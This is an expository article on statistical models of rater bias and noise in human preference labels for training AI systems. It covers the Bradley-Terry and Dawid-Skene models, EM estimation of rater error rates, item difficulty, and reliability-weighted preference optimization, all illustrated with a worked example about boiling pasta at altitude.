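# Statistical models of rater bias and noise in learning human preferences

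## What a rater model assumes and tries to recover

A rater model is a statistical description of how people turn their opinion of an item into a rating. Researchers build these models because human ratings contain mistakes but are often the only evidence available. One large use today is in training AI systems, where chatbot developers pay people to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through data platforms. A person who does this work is called a rater, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Researchers use a rater model to estimate the underlying preference behind the labels, which is roughly the judgment the rater would have given if nothing had gone wrong. Models differ in what they count as going wrong,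 and much of the subject concerns those differences.

### Five reasons for one choice

Suppose a user in the mountains asks a chatbot why pasta takes so long to cook there. Answer A correctly explains in two sentences that air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta needs more time. Answer B is four paragraphs long. It gives the same explanation and some useful tips about lids and sauces, but near the end it falsely claims that a spoonful of salt will bring the boiling point back to normal. A spoonful raises the boiling point of a pot of water by a small fraction of a degree, and the altitude has lowered it by several degrees. A rater instructed to choose the more helpful answer chooses B.

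The rater may have meant A and clicked B by mistake, or may have read carelessly and never reached the sentence about salt. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded this kind of reading by blurring the text of 1,000 answer pairs, so that it was legible only under the mouse cursor, and logging what 300 raters uncovered. The skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, where B's error is. Two raters of the same pair agreed 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But raters who agreed had uncovered about as much of the text as raters who disagreed (58% against 57% of the words), so skimming alone does not identify a bad label.

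A third possibility is that the rater prefers longer answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the opening of an answer often disproportionately influences the choice, and that people favour answers that flatter them or agree with what they already think. The fourth possibility is that the rater read every word and falsely believes that salt works.

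Finally, the rater may know that the salt claim is wrong and still think the tips worth more than one minor error, which is not a mistake. Such differences are common in hard cases. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 answers on which native Arabic raters differed most about cultural appropriateness. Each answer had received both the lowest and the highest score on a five-point scale, and in almost all cases the raters at both extremes had given coherent justifications based on incompatible criteria. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found low agreement among seven raters of model-written text, but for each of six raters, the overall choice tracked one particular quality of the text far more closely than random clicking would produce. That quality was narrative clarity for some raters and emotional immediacy for others.

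Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two raters with the same values can therefore disagree because they answered different questions. Better instructions would resolve that disagreement, but not one caused by a real difference in values.

### How preference labels shape an AI system

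The preference label for the pasta question is the same in all five cases, and developers train on it regardless. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

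Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the objective of this last step as the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the user's request, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the language model in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and λ is the weight on that distance. Many papers call this weight β, but β means something else below. The optimal π gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

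Because of that exponential, a modest error in the scores can become a large change in behaviour. Suppose the raters' liking for length adds 0.5 to B's score, and λ is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds that the chatbot produces B instead of A rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, though actual training only approximates the optimum.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the reliability parameter

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Most use the Bradley-Terry model:

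P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A deserves a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the chance that a rater picks A is σ(1), about 73%. The model therefore predicts that raters pick B about 27% of the time, but it doesn't specify why. Raters pick A 50% of the time when the gap is 0 and about 95% of the time when it is 3.

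Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each label, the training procedure computes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and it tries to minimize the total. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A adds 0.31 to the total and a label for B adds 1.31, so every label for B reduces the fitted gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater actually used. The score will therefore reflect length if raters relied on it. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

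Raters differ in how closely their choices follow the scores, and a reliability parameter β expresses this:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

With β = 1 this is the plain Bradley-Terry model, and a gap of 1 gives 73% as before. With β = 0 the scores have no effect, and the rater picks each answer half the time. With β = −1 the probability of A falls to 27%. This rater can tell the answers apart but tends to pick the worse one, perhaps after misreading which button means "better". As β grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the higher-scoring answer approaches 100%. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a justification for this family of curves. If all we know about a chooser is how far their average reward falls short of the best possible, the distribution that assumes nothing else is the exponential one above (for two options, the logistic).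 Each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

A single β, however, cannot capture systematic bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β amounts to assuming uniform random error, with no systematic lean. In the pasta example, suppose A is better by 1, but raters add 1.5 to whichever answer is longer, here B. They then choose A with probability σ(1 − 1.5), or 38%. In a second pair, where the longer answer is better by 1, they choose it with probability σ(1 + 1.5), or 92%. No single β can reproduce both figures, because the first requires β = −0.5 and the second requires β = 2.5.

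*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to choose well. However, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that a β fitted to the data approximates many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. With a lower β, each choice counts as weaker evidence about the rewards, which limits the damage from a bias without identifying it.

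### Noise, bias and differences of values

Noise is error that varies unpredictably from one rating to the next and averages out over many ratings. Slips and random picks by a careless rater are both noise. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so more ratings from the same rater do not remove it. A preference for longer answers is a bias if the goal is to find the more accurate answer, and a false belief about salt causes bias whenever salt comes up. Shared bias is the part of a bias that all raters in the data have in common. A difference in values is not an error, because each rater has correctly reported their own preference.

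If 1,000 raters judge the pasta answers independently with only noise, and each has a 73% chance of choosing A, about 731 will choose it, give or take about 14, and the majority will be right. If all of them also add 1.5 for length, about 378 will choose A and the majority will be wrong. Recruiting another 10,000 raters with the same bias would make the wrong result more certain.

In real data, bias and noise overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues found what looks like pure noise in one rater, who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, where raters scored how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Because the inconsistent raters also leaned towards permissiveness, averaging over everyone would not have cancelled the bias.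 Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters were not necessarily more accurate.

Separating bias from values is harder still, because it requires deciding when a rater's choice is not what the rater really wants. Horter and colleagues assume that people hold true preferences which a cognitive bias can obscure, and they admit that overruling an explicit choice risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. This is a fairly good defence for correcting the rater who was wrong about salt, but it doesn't justify correcting the rater who wanted the cooking tips.

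### Likelihood and identifiability

Statisticians estimate hidden quantities from labels using the likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to the observed labels when its parameters are set to particular values. Suppose ten raters compare the pasta answers and seven choose A. If g is the gap r_A − r_B, the likelihood under the plain Bradley-Terry model is σ(g)⁷ · (1 − σ(g))³, up to a constant. It peaks where σ(g) = 0.7, which gives g ≈ 0.85, so the best estimate is that A is better by a moderate margin.

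Now suppose nobody knows β. The likelihood depends only on the product βg, so several quite different accounts fit the seven-to-three split equally well:

- β = 1 and g = 0.85: A is moderately better and the raters are ordinarily reliable.
- β = 2 and g = 0.42: A is slightly better and the raters are sharp.
- β = −1 and g = −0.85: B is better and the raters tend to choose the worse answer.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Here only the product βg is identifiable. Ten thousand raters would determine it to within a few hundredths but leave β and g as uncertain as before. Comparing more answers does not help by itself, because doubling every score and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning some items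 whose scores are known from elsewhere. The plain Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by setting β to 1 by convention.

Labels also leave other quantities undetermined. Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so a score has no absolute meaning, though this is harmless when only comparisons matter. Mixtures of raters are a bigger problem, because if labels for a pair split evenly, every rater may be indifferent, or half may firmly want brevity and the other half detail. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed population, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

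### The parts of a rater model

Every rater model has a rule that relates a hidden quantity to the ratings, and assumptions that let researchers infer that quantity from the ratings. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the hidden quantity is the set of scores and the rule is the logistic function. The model assumes that all raters work from the same scores, that β equals 1, and that the labels are independent given the scores. Other models have the same parts but define them differently. When items fall into categories, for example, the hidden quantity is the true category and the rule is a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that a rater gives each label for each true category.

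Each part can fail. Some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because the three score gaps would all have to be positive and yet add up to zero. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that raters always have a settled preference for the hidden quantity to represent. The assumptions are the least visible part, and they often affect the conclusion most. In the seven-to-three example, only the assumption that β is positive rules out the interpretation that B is the better answer.

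Researchers can detect some of these failures from the labels, such as a cycle if they collect all three comparisons, but not the reversed reading of the pasta labels. The central question about any rater model is therefore which errors researchers can remove by comparing ratings with one another and which they cannot. If one rater makes a mistake on the pasta question, the other raters' labels outweigh it. A careless rater agrees with colleagues no more often than chance, and a rater with an unusual liking for length disagrees with them in a regular pattern. But if every rater believes that a spoonful of salt makes up for the altitude, their labels agree, and researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as a thermometer reading from the pot, to find the error.

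## Estimating each rater's error rates from agreement between raters

Researchers can estimate how often each rater is right without knowing the right answers, as long as several raters label the same items. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, which contain errors and often can't be checked against the truth. Their model is now the usual starting point for combining labels from crowds of online raters, and researchers also apply it to preference labels.

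### The Dawid-Skene model

The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. The share of items whose true label is t is b_t. Each rater j has a confusion matrix C_j, where C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t, so the diagonal entries are the probabilities of being right. With K possible labels, the matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, or two for a yes-or-no question and six when a rater can choose A, B or a tie.

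*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun et al., 2018) shows the estimated confusion matrices of two players of Phrase Detectives, an online game in which people sort phrases from a text into four categories. One player had confessed to spamming. Whatever the true category, this player chose "new to the text" at least 92% of the time, so the rows of the matrix are almost identical. The other player was right on 96% of new phrases and 94% of phrases that refer back to an earlier mention, but on only 72% of phrases that describe a property, and usually mistook the rest for new ones. A single accuracy figure would hide that weakness. It would also overstate the spammer's reliability, because most phrases in such texts are new.

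The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one rater's error does not help to predict another's. The probability of all the labels on an item is then a product over raters, summed over the true labels that the item might have:

P(labels on item i) = Σ_t b_t · Π_j C_j(t, L_ij)

Here L_ij is rater j's label for item i, and the product covers the raters who labelled it. Multiplying this expression over all items gives the likelihood. A spammer does no harm, because their label has the same probability under every true label and cancels out. Raters who share the mistaken belief about the spoonful of salt do more damage, because their errors are not independent.

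### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose that there are two equally common labels, coded +1 and −1, and that rater i is right with probability p_i whichever label is true. Rater i's label then equals the truth times z_i, where z_i is +1 when the rater is right and −1 when the rater is wrong. In the product of two raters' labels the truth appears twice, and since its square is always 1 it drops out, leaving z_i · z_j. The average of z_i is p_i − (1 − p_i), or 2p_i − 1. By conditional independence, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

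E[L_i · L_j] = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The left-hand side is the share of items on which the two raters agree minus the share on which they disagree, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Take three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so that 2p − 1 is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items and disagree on 26%, which gives 0.48. The figure for raters 1 and 3 is 0.32, and for raters 2 and 3 it is 0.24. A researcher who has only these three figures can compute

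0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The factors for raters 2 and 3 cancel, so (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64. Taking the square root gives 2p_1 − 1 = 0.8, so p_1 = 0.9. The same calculation for the other two raters recovers p_2 = 0.8 and p_3 = 0.7.

Agreement between two raters is not enough to determine each rater's accuracy. For example, if they make independent errors on binary comparisons and their agreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate by 0.48, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, about 0.85 each, or 1 and 0.74.

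Real agreement rates also contain sampling error. With 1,000 shared items, the estimate of p_1 is typically off by about 0.025, and with 100 items by about 0.08. The error grows quickly if raters 2 and 3 are close to guessing, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method for two-label data. The bound depends on the reliability of the three most informative raters and the mean reliability of all raters. An algorithm based on correlations within triplets of raters achieves this bound.

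### The EM algorithm

When there are more than two labels, lopsided errors or raters who skip items, researchers usually maximise the likelihood instead. Filling in the confusion matrices by counting would require the true labels, which are unknown, so the EM algorithm alternates between computing the probable true labels from the current matrices and re-estimating the matrices from those probabilities. It needs a starting guess, and Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, start with equally common labels and matrices that favour the correct label.

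The E-step (for "expectation") uses the current matrices to compute the probability that item i has true label t:

w_i(t) = b_t · Π_j C_j(t, L_ij) / Σ_s b_s · Π_j C_j(s, L_ij)

The M-step (for "maximisation") then re-estimates the matrices by counting, with each item split between the possible true labels in proportion to w:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of w_i(t) over items that rater j labelled k) / (sum of w_i(t) over all items that rater j labelled)

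The new b_t is the average of w_i(t) over all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose the three raters above label 100 items. On average all three agree on 51 of them, rater 1 stands alone on 11, rater 2 on 15 and rater 3 on 23. Start with a guess of 0.7 for everyone, and keep the errors symmetric. In the first E-step, three agreeing raters are right with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93%, and two raters who outvote a third are right with probability 70%. The M-step adds up rater 1's expected successes:

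51 × 0.927 + 38 × 0.7 + 11 × 0.3 = 77.2

Rater 1's estimate therefore rises to 0.77, while raters 2 and 3 move to 0.76 and 0.72. Rater 1 gains most because they least often disagree with both other raters. Rater 1's labels carry more weight in the next E-step, and the second round gives estimates of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.73. After five rounds the estimates are 0.87, 0.82 and 0.71, and later rounds slowly approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, although on harder problems the algorithm can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest.

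With the final accuracies, a unanimous label is 99% likely to be right, but a label chosen by raters 2 and 3 over rater 1 is only 51% likely to be right. The majority's choice is always the more probable one in this example, so a simple vote would produce the same labels, but it wouldn't show that 11 of the 100 are almost as likely to be wrong as right. If the accuracies were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first rater's label would be more probable even when the other two disagreed with it.

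On real data, estimating raters' error rates can give much more accurate labels than majority vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on three datasets from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. On bird images, majority vote mislabelled 21.3% of items, while Dawid-Skene with EM mislabelled 12.0%. The figures were 10.3% and 7.3% for deciding whether one sentence implies another, and 34.9% and 30.0% on a text-retrieval dataset. The gain shrinks when the raters are good. Liu and Wang studied 148 trained raters at a search engine company who judged the relevance of web pages to queries, and found that majority vote did almost as well as their best model.

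### When the labels determine the error rates

A rough test of identifiability is whether the data provide at least as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. For a question with two labels, three raters can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The full Dawid-Skene model also has seven unknowns, two for each rater and one for how common the labels are. With two raters, there are five unknowns but only three independent numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues give the general condition that at least three raters must label enough of the same items and their confusion matrices must be non-singular, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. The spammer's matrix is singular, as is that of anyone who answers a two-label question at random.

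Raters do not all need to label every item. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) show in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that agreement between pairs of raters can be enough to estimate each rater's error rates if, for every label, some rater hardly ever gives that label wrongly. They suggest assigning items so that every pair of raters labels some in common. With this overlap, one well-trained rater's labels make it possible to estimate the other raters' error rates, even if nobody knows in advance which rater is well trained.

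If there are only two raters in total, many settings of the matrices fit their ratings equally well, so estimating error rates requires other information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to two language models acting as raters, using 400 human labels to set the starting values and a prior assumption that the raters are mostly right. The result depends heavily on these starting values and the prior.

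However many raters there are, their agreement rates stay the same if every true label is reversed and each rater is usually wrong instead of usually right. In the earlier example, the square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which would make the three raters right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. EM converges to this solution if it starts from accuracies of 0.3 instead of 0.7. This is the β = −1 reading of the pasta labels, applied to a whole dataset. With K labels, the true labels can be renamed in K! ways without changing the fit.

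Excluding the swapped solution requires an assumption about the raters, usually that most of them do better than chance. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) enforce a stricter version, requiring every rater to be more likely to give the positive label to a positive item than to a negative one. They warn against this constraint when some raters are adversarial, and they call a mostly adversarial crowd an open problem. Paun and colleagues instead used a few known answers, about five per category, to match the model's categories to the right labels. Assuming that most raters do better than chance is mild for ordinary crowds, but the assumption concerns performance over a whole dataset, so it does not guarantee that the majority is right about any particular kind of item, such as questions about salt and boiling water.

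### Raters with few labels

Dawid and Skene's original method estimates each rater's confusion matrix separately, which works badly for raters who have labelled few items. Someone who labels four items and agrees with the consensus on all four gets an estimated accuracy of 100%. Bayesian versions add a prior distribution over the matrices, and hierarchical versions also estimate that prior from the whole group of raters, which is called partial pooling. Suppose the prior counts as much as 20 earlier labels, 16 of them correct. The rater with four correct labels out of four then gets 20/24, or 83%. A rater with 300 correct labels out of 400 gets 316/420, or 75%, almost the same as without pooling.

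Liu and Wang tested this on simulated labels from three raters. With 2,000 items or more, the separate estimates recovered the true labels slightly better than the pooled ones. With fewer items, the separate estimates quickly became less accurate, while the pooled model stayed above 90% accuracy with as few as five items.

Pooling can also reduce accuracy. Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. In the sentence-implication task, majority vote was right on 90% of items, Dawid-Skene on 92% and its hierarchical version on 93%. A model that gave all raters the same matrix reached only 89%. But on Phrase Detectives, Dawid-Skene scored 94% and the hierarchical version only 89%, barely above majority vote at 88%. A few skilled players had made most of the judgments in that dataset, and many much weaker players had made the rest. Paun and colleagues conclude that a prior built around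 one average does not suit such different groups, and suggest a prior with several peaks. On the other two datasets, all the models did about equally well.

### Items of unequal difficulty

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that all items with the same true label are equally hard. When they are not, it overestimates the raters' accuracy, because raters who are all reliable on the easy items and all unreliable on the hard ones agree more often than independent raters with constant accuracy would. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of the easy items and 55% of the hard ones, and half the items are hard. Their average accuracy is 75%, for which the model predicts an agreement figure of 0.5², or 0.25. The actual figure is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.41, and the three-rater calculation then gives an accuracy of 82%.

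*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a simple alternative called GLAD, with one ability for each rater, one difficulty for each item and symmetric errors. The paper recommends either GLAD or Dawid-Skene for combining labels from several language models when they often disagree. Han and colleagues go further and combine the two ideas, borrowing a formula from educational testing:

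P(rater j is right on item i) = g_i + (1 − g_i) · σ(s_i(a_j − d_i))

Here a_j is the rater's ability, with separate values for positive and negative items, and d_i is the item's difficulty. The discrimination s_i is how sharply the item separates able raters from the rest, and g_i is the chance of guessing correctly. With s = 1 and g = 0, a rater of ability 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 0 and 27% of the time at difficulty 3. The formula therefore allows for questions that most people get wrong, which may include the pasta question. We can detect such a question from the labels only if more able raters answer it differently. Otherwise, it looks like an easy question with the opposite answer.

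Han and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters matter by simulating new labels from each fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. In one dataset, five dentists had each judged about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. The Dawid-Skene model reproduced how many positive ratings each dentist gave, but not how many each X-ray received. It predicted too many split votes. Adding item difficulty fixed this. In the sentence-implication data, models with item difficulty also came closer to the real spread of votes, but no model passed the check on votes per item.

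Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, ran a broader test on seven crowdsourced datasets with two labels and known answers. They first asked whether a rater's accuracy depends on which label is true. They shuffled the true labels among the items 999 times and checked whether the real gap in accuracy between the two labels was unusually large compared with the gaps in the shuffled data. It was in all seven datasets, with the typical gap ranging from 6.5 percentage points for the sentiment of film reviews to 41 points for bird images. These results count against assuming symmetric errors, which kept the three-rater calculation short, and in favour of using full confusion matrices.

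Dawid-Skene fitted three of the seven datasets best, and a model with one difficulty per item, estimated separately for each true label, best fitted the other four. Discrimination parameters did not improve the fit. Burrell and Schoenebeck also looked for the exceptional experts that some methods try to find and follow, and saw a clearly separate group only in the bird data. Most datasets had a large cluster of fairly reliable raters and a tail of worse ones, so a method gains more from giving the worse raters less weight than from searching for experts.

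How much of this applies to preference labels depends on the comparison. If answers appear in random order, "A is better" and "B is better" should be equally hard to recognise. Han and colleagues recommend assuming symmetric errors for choices like this, such as between two consumer brands. A tie option breaks the symmetry because some raters use it far more readily than others.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

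*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid-Skene model to chatbot training, in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each rater's verdict on a pair of answers becomes one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. EM then estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater and a probable true label for each pair. The method treats every pair as a separate item, so it does not use the continuous scores of a Bradley-Terry model.

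Huang and colleagues discard the pairs whose most probable label is a tie and train on the rest, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, or one of two variants called SimPO and IPO. They also give each pair a weight. A rater's reliability is the average of the diagonal of the confusion matrix. For each pair they add up the reliabilities of the raters on either side, ignoring ties, and compute the entropy H of the split, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even one. The weight is

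½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

A pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the raters are unanimous and 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split three to two, so the split pair still counts more than half as much.

The first of their two datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs and 227 identified raters. Estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A tail of raters fell below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to how few pairs these raters had labelled. Partial pooling would help in this situation.

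The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has 11,824 pairs but does not identify its raters. Huang and colleagues instead used each rating's position in the list for its pair, as if one person had given all the first ratings, another all the second, and so on up to six. The estimated reliability of the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, whereas it would have been about the same for all six if raters had been placed in them at random. Three positions had higher average scores with less spread, and another had unusually small gaps between the two answers. The positions therefore carry some information, but it may reflect how the dataset's compilers ordered the ratings as much as who gave them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using positions in place of raters may add noise.

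They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how often an AI judge preferred their answers to those of a fixed reference model. The table gives these win rates in percent, first without RGPO and then with it. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 everyday requests, and its win rates are corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder requests.

| Data and training method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
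|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
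| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

The method raised the win rate in 22 of the 24 comparisons, typically by about two points. The largest gains came where ordinary training had made the model much worse, as with SimPO on HelpSteer2, and there the method mostly reduced the loss. Llama still scored only 26.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 36.9% without preference training, and on AlpacaEval 2 every Qwen model trained on HelpSteer2 did worse than the untrained one.

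Huang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on MultiPref, removing each part of the method in turn. The full method raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the weights the score was 37.5%, and with the weights but without the Dawid-Skene EM estimates it was only 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, the full method gained almost three points, but the weights alone lowered the win rate from 43.7% to 42.5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the Dawid-Skene part, though its size is uncertain. When Huang and colleagues varied the steepness of the weights, the AlpacaEval 2 score moved between 36.1% and 39.1% in no clear order, a range as wide as the full method's gain.

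The EM estimates mainly increase the number of ties. Under an equal-weight vote, 12.3% of MultiPref pairs are ties, compared with 29.0% under RGPO. On HelpSteer2, the share rises from 11.7% to 31.9%. Ties are dropped from the training data, so the MultiPref training set shrinks by 19%, from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. Huang and colleagues report that training takes about 19% less time and credit this partly to cleaner data, but the smaller number of pairs accounts for it.

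The improvement might then come from dropping contested pairs, which would not require estimating anyone's reliability. As a check, Huang and colleagues dropped the ratings that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 figure to only 36.1% and the Arena-Hard figure to 45.2%. But it removed 1,712 of 41,844 ratings, about 4%, far less than RGPO discards. A closer comparison would drop as many pairs as RGPO does, starting with those with the narrowest votes.

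### What a win rate can show about recovered preferences

A higher win rate is evidence that the cleaned labels make better training data by the AI judge's standards, and labels cleaned at random would be unlikely to produce gains in 22 of 24 comparisons. But the judge compares the finished chatbot's answers with those of GPT-4 versions from 2023. It does not evaluate the pairs that the 227 raters compared, so the win rate does not show whether RGPO recovered those raters' preferences. If the method had discarded a minority's sincere preferences along with the careless clicks, the win rate could still have risen, provided that the judge agreed with the majority.

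The judge is also biased. For Qwen trained with SimPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16 points before correction for length, from 69.1% to 85.4%, but by only 7 points after it. This suggests that much of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers. If raters and judge both overvalue length, a method that reinforces this preference will look like an improvement.

Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary of conflicting judgments and need not be the one correct answer. Under this definition, a rater's reliability measures agreement with the summary. Someone who consistently values brevity in a group that values detail will score low, much as a careless rater does. Telling the two apart would take other evidence, such as whether the rater gives the same verdict when shown a pair again. To check the recovered labels, researchers would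 need pairs whose better answer was established independently, much as Paun and colleagues scored their six models against known answers.

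## Rater reliability and label noise in pairwise comparisons

The Dawid-Skene model treats each pair of answers as a separate question, so it can check a rater only on pairs that other raters have also labelled. But the same answer appears in many pairs, so labels on other pairs also provide evidence about the rater. If most raters put A above B and B above C, someone who picks C over A is probably mistaken, even if nobody else has compared A with C. To use this information, researchers fit one set of Bradley-Terry scores for all raters and add parameters for each rater.

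### Four models of the rater

Let g be the score of item i minus the score of item j. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, every rater picks i with probability σ(g). Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a model called Crowd-BT, in which rater s reports the true preference with probability η_s and its reverse otherwise:

P(s picks i) = η_s · σ(g) + (1 − η_s) · σ(−g)

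A rater with η = 1 follows the plain model, a rater with η = 0.5 chooses at random regardless of the items, and a rater with η = 0 gives reversed labels. Fitting the model with η therefore ignores the labels of a rater who chooses at random and flips those of a rater who misread the instructions and chose the wrong item each time.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise picks at random. This is the same formula with η = (1 + q)/2, except that it cannot represent raters who are usually wrong. Their EM algorithm also weights each label by the probability that it was an informed choice. If q is 0.6 and the current scores give A a 95% chance of winning, that probability is 74% for a label favoring A and 13% for a label favoring B. This protects the scores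 from careless clicks, but it also gives less weight to a rater who notices an error that everyone else missed.

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) instead gives each rater a personal noise level. In its Bradley-Terry version, this is the reliability parameter β with a separate value for each rater:

P(s picks i) = σ(β_s · g)

The two formulas give the same predictions for raters who choose at random, but different ones for raters who are partly reliable. At a gap of 1, a rater with η = 0.8 and a rater with β = 0.57 both pick the better item 64% of the time. At a gap of 5, the first still picks it only 80% of the time, while the second picks it 95% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits mistakes that are as likely on easy pairs as on hard ones, such as pressing the wrong button, while the heterogeneous model suits raters who judge large differences well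 but often misjudge small ones.

Neither model describes a rater who favours whatever is on the left of the screen. If the positions are random, someone who always clicks left is right half the time, so Crowd-BT estimates η at about 0.5 and learns nothing from them. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, designed FactorBT for such cases:

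P(s picks i) = σ(γ_s) · σ(g) + (1 − σ(γ_s)) · σ(b_s · x)

In FactorBT, rater s judges the items with probability σ(γ_s) and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features of the task. The vector x lists these features, for example +1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_s is how strongly the rater reacts to each. Suppose a rater judges half the time and picks the left item the other half. A pick on the right must then come from a judgment, so FactorBT gives it full weight, while a pick on the left gets less because it may not. Crowd-BT would give both picks the same weight. FactorBT works only for features that the researcher has recorded and declared irrelevant.

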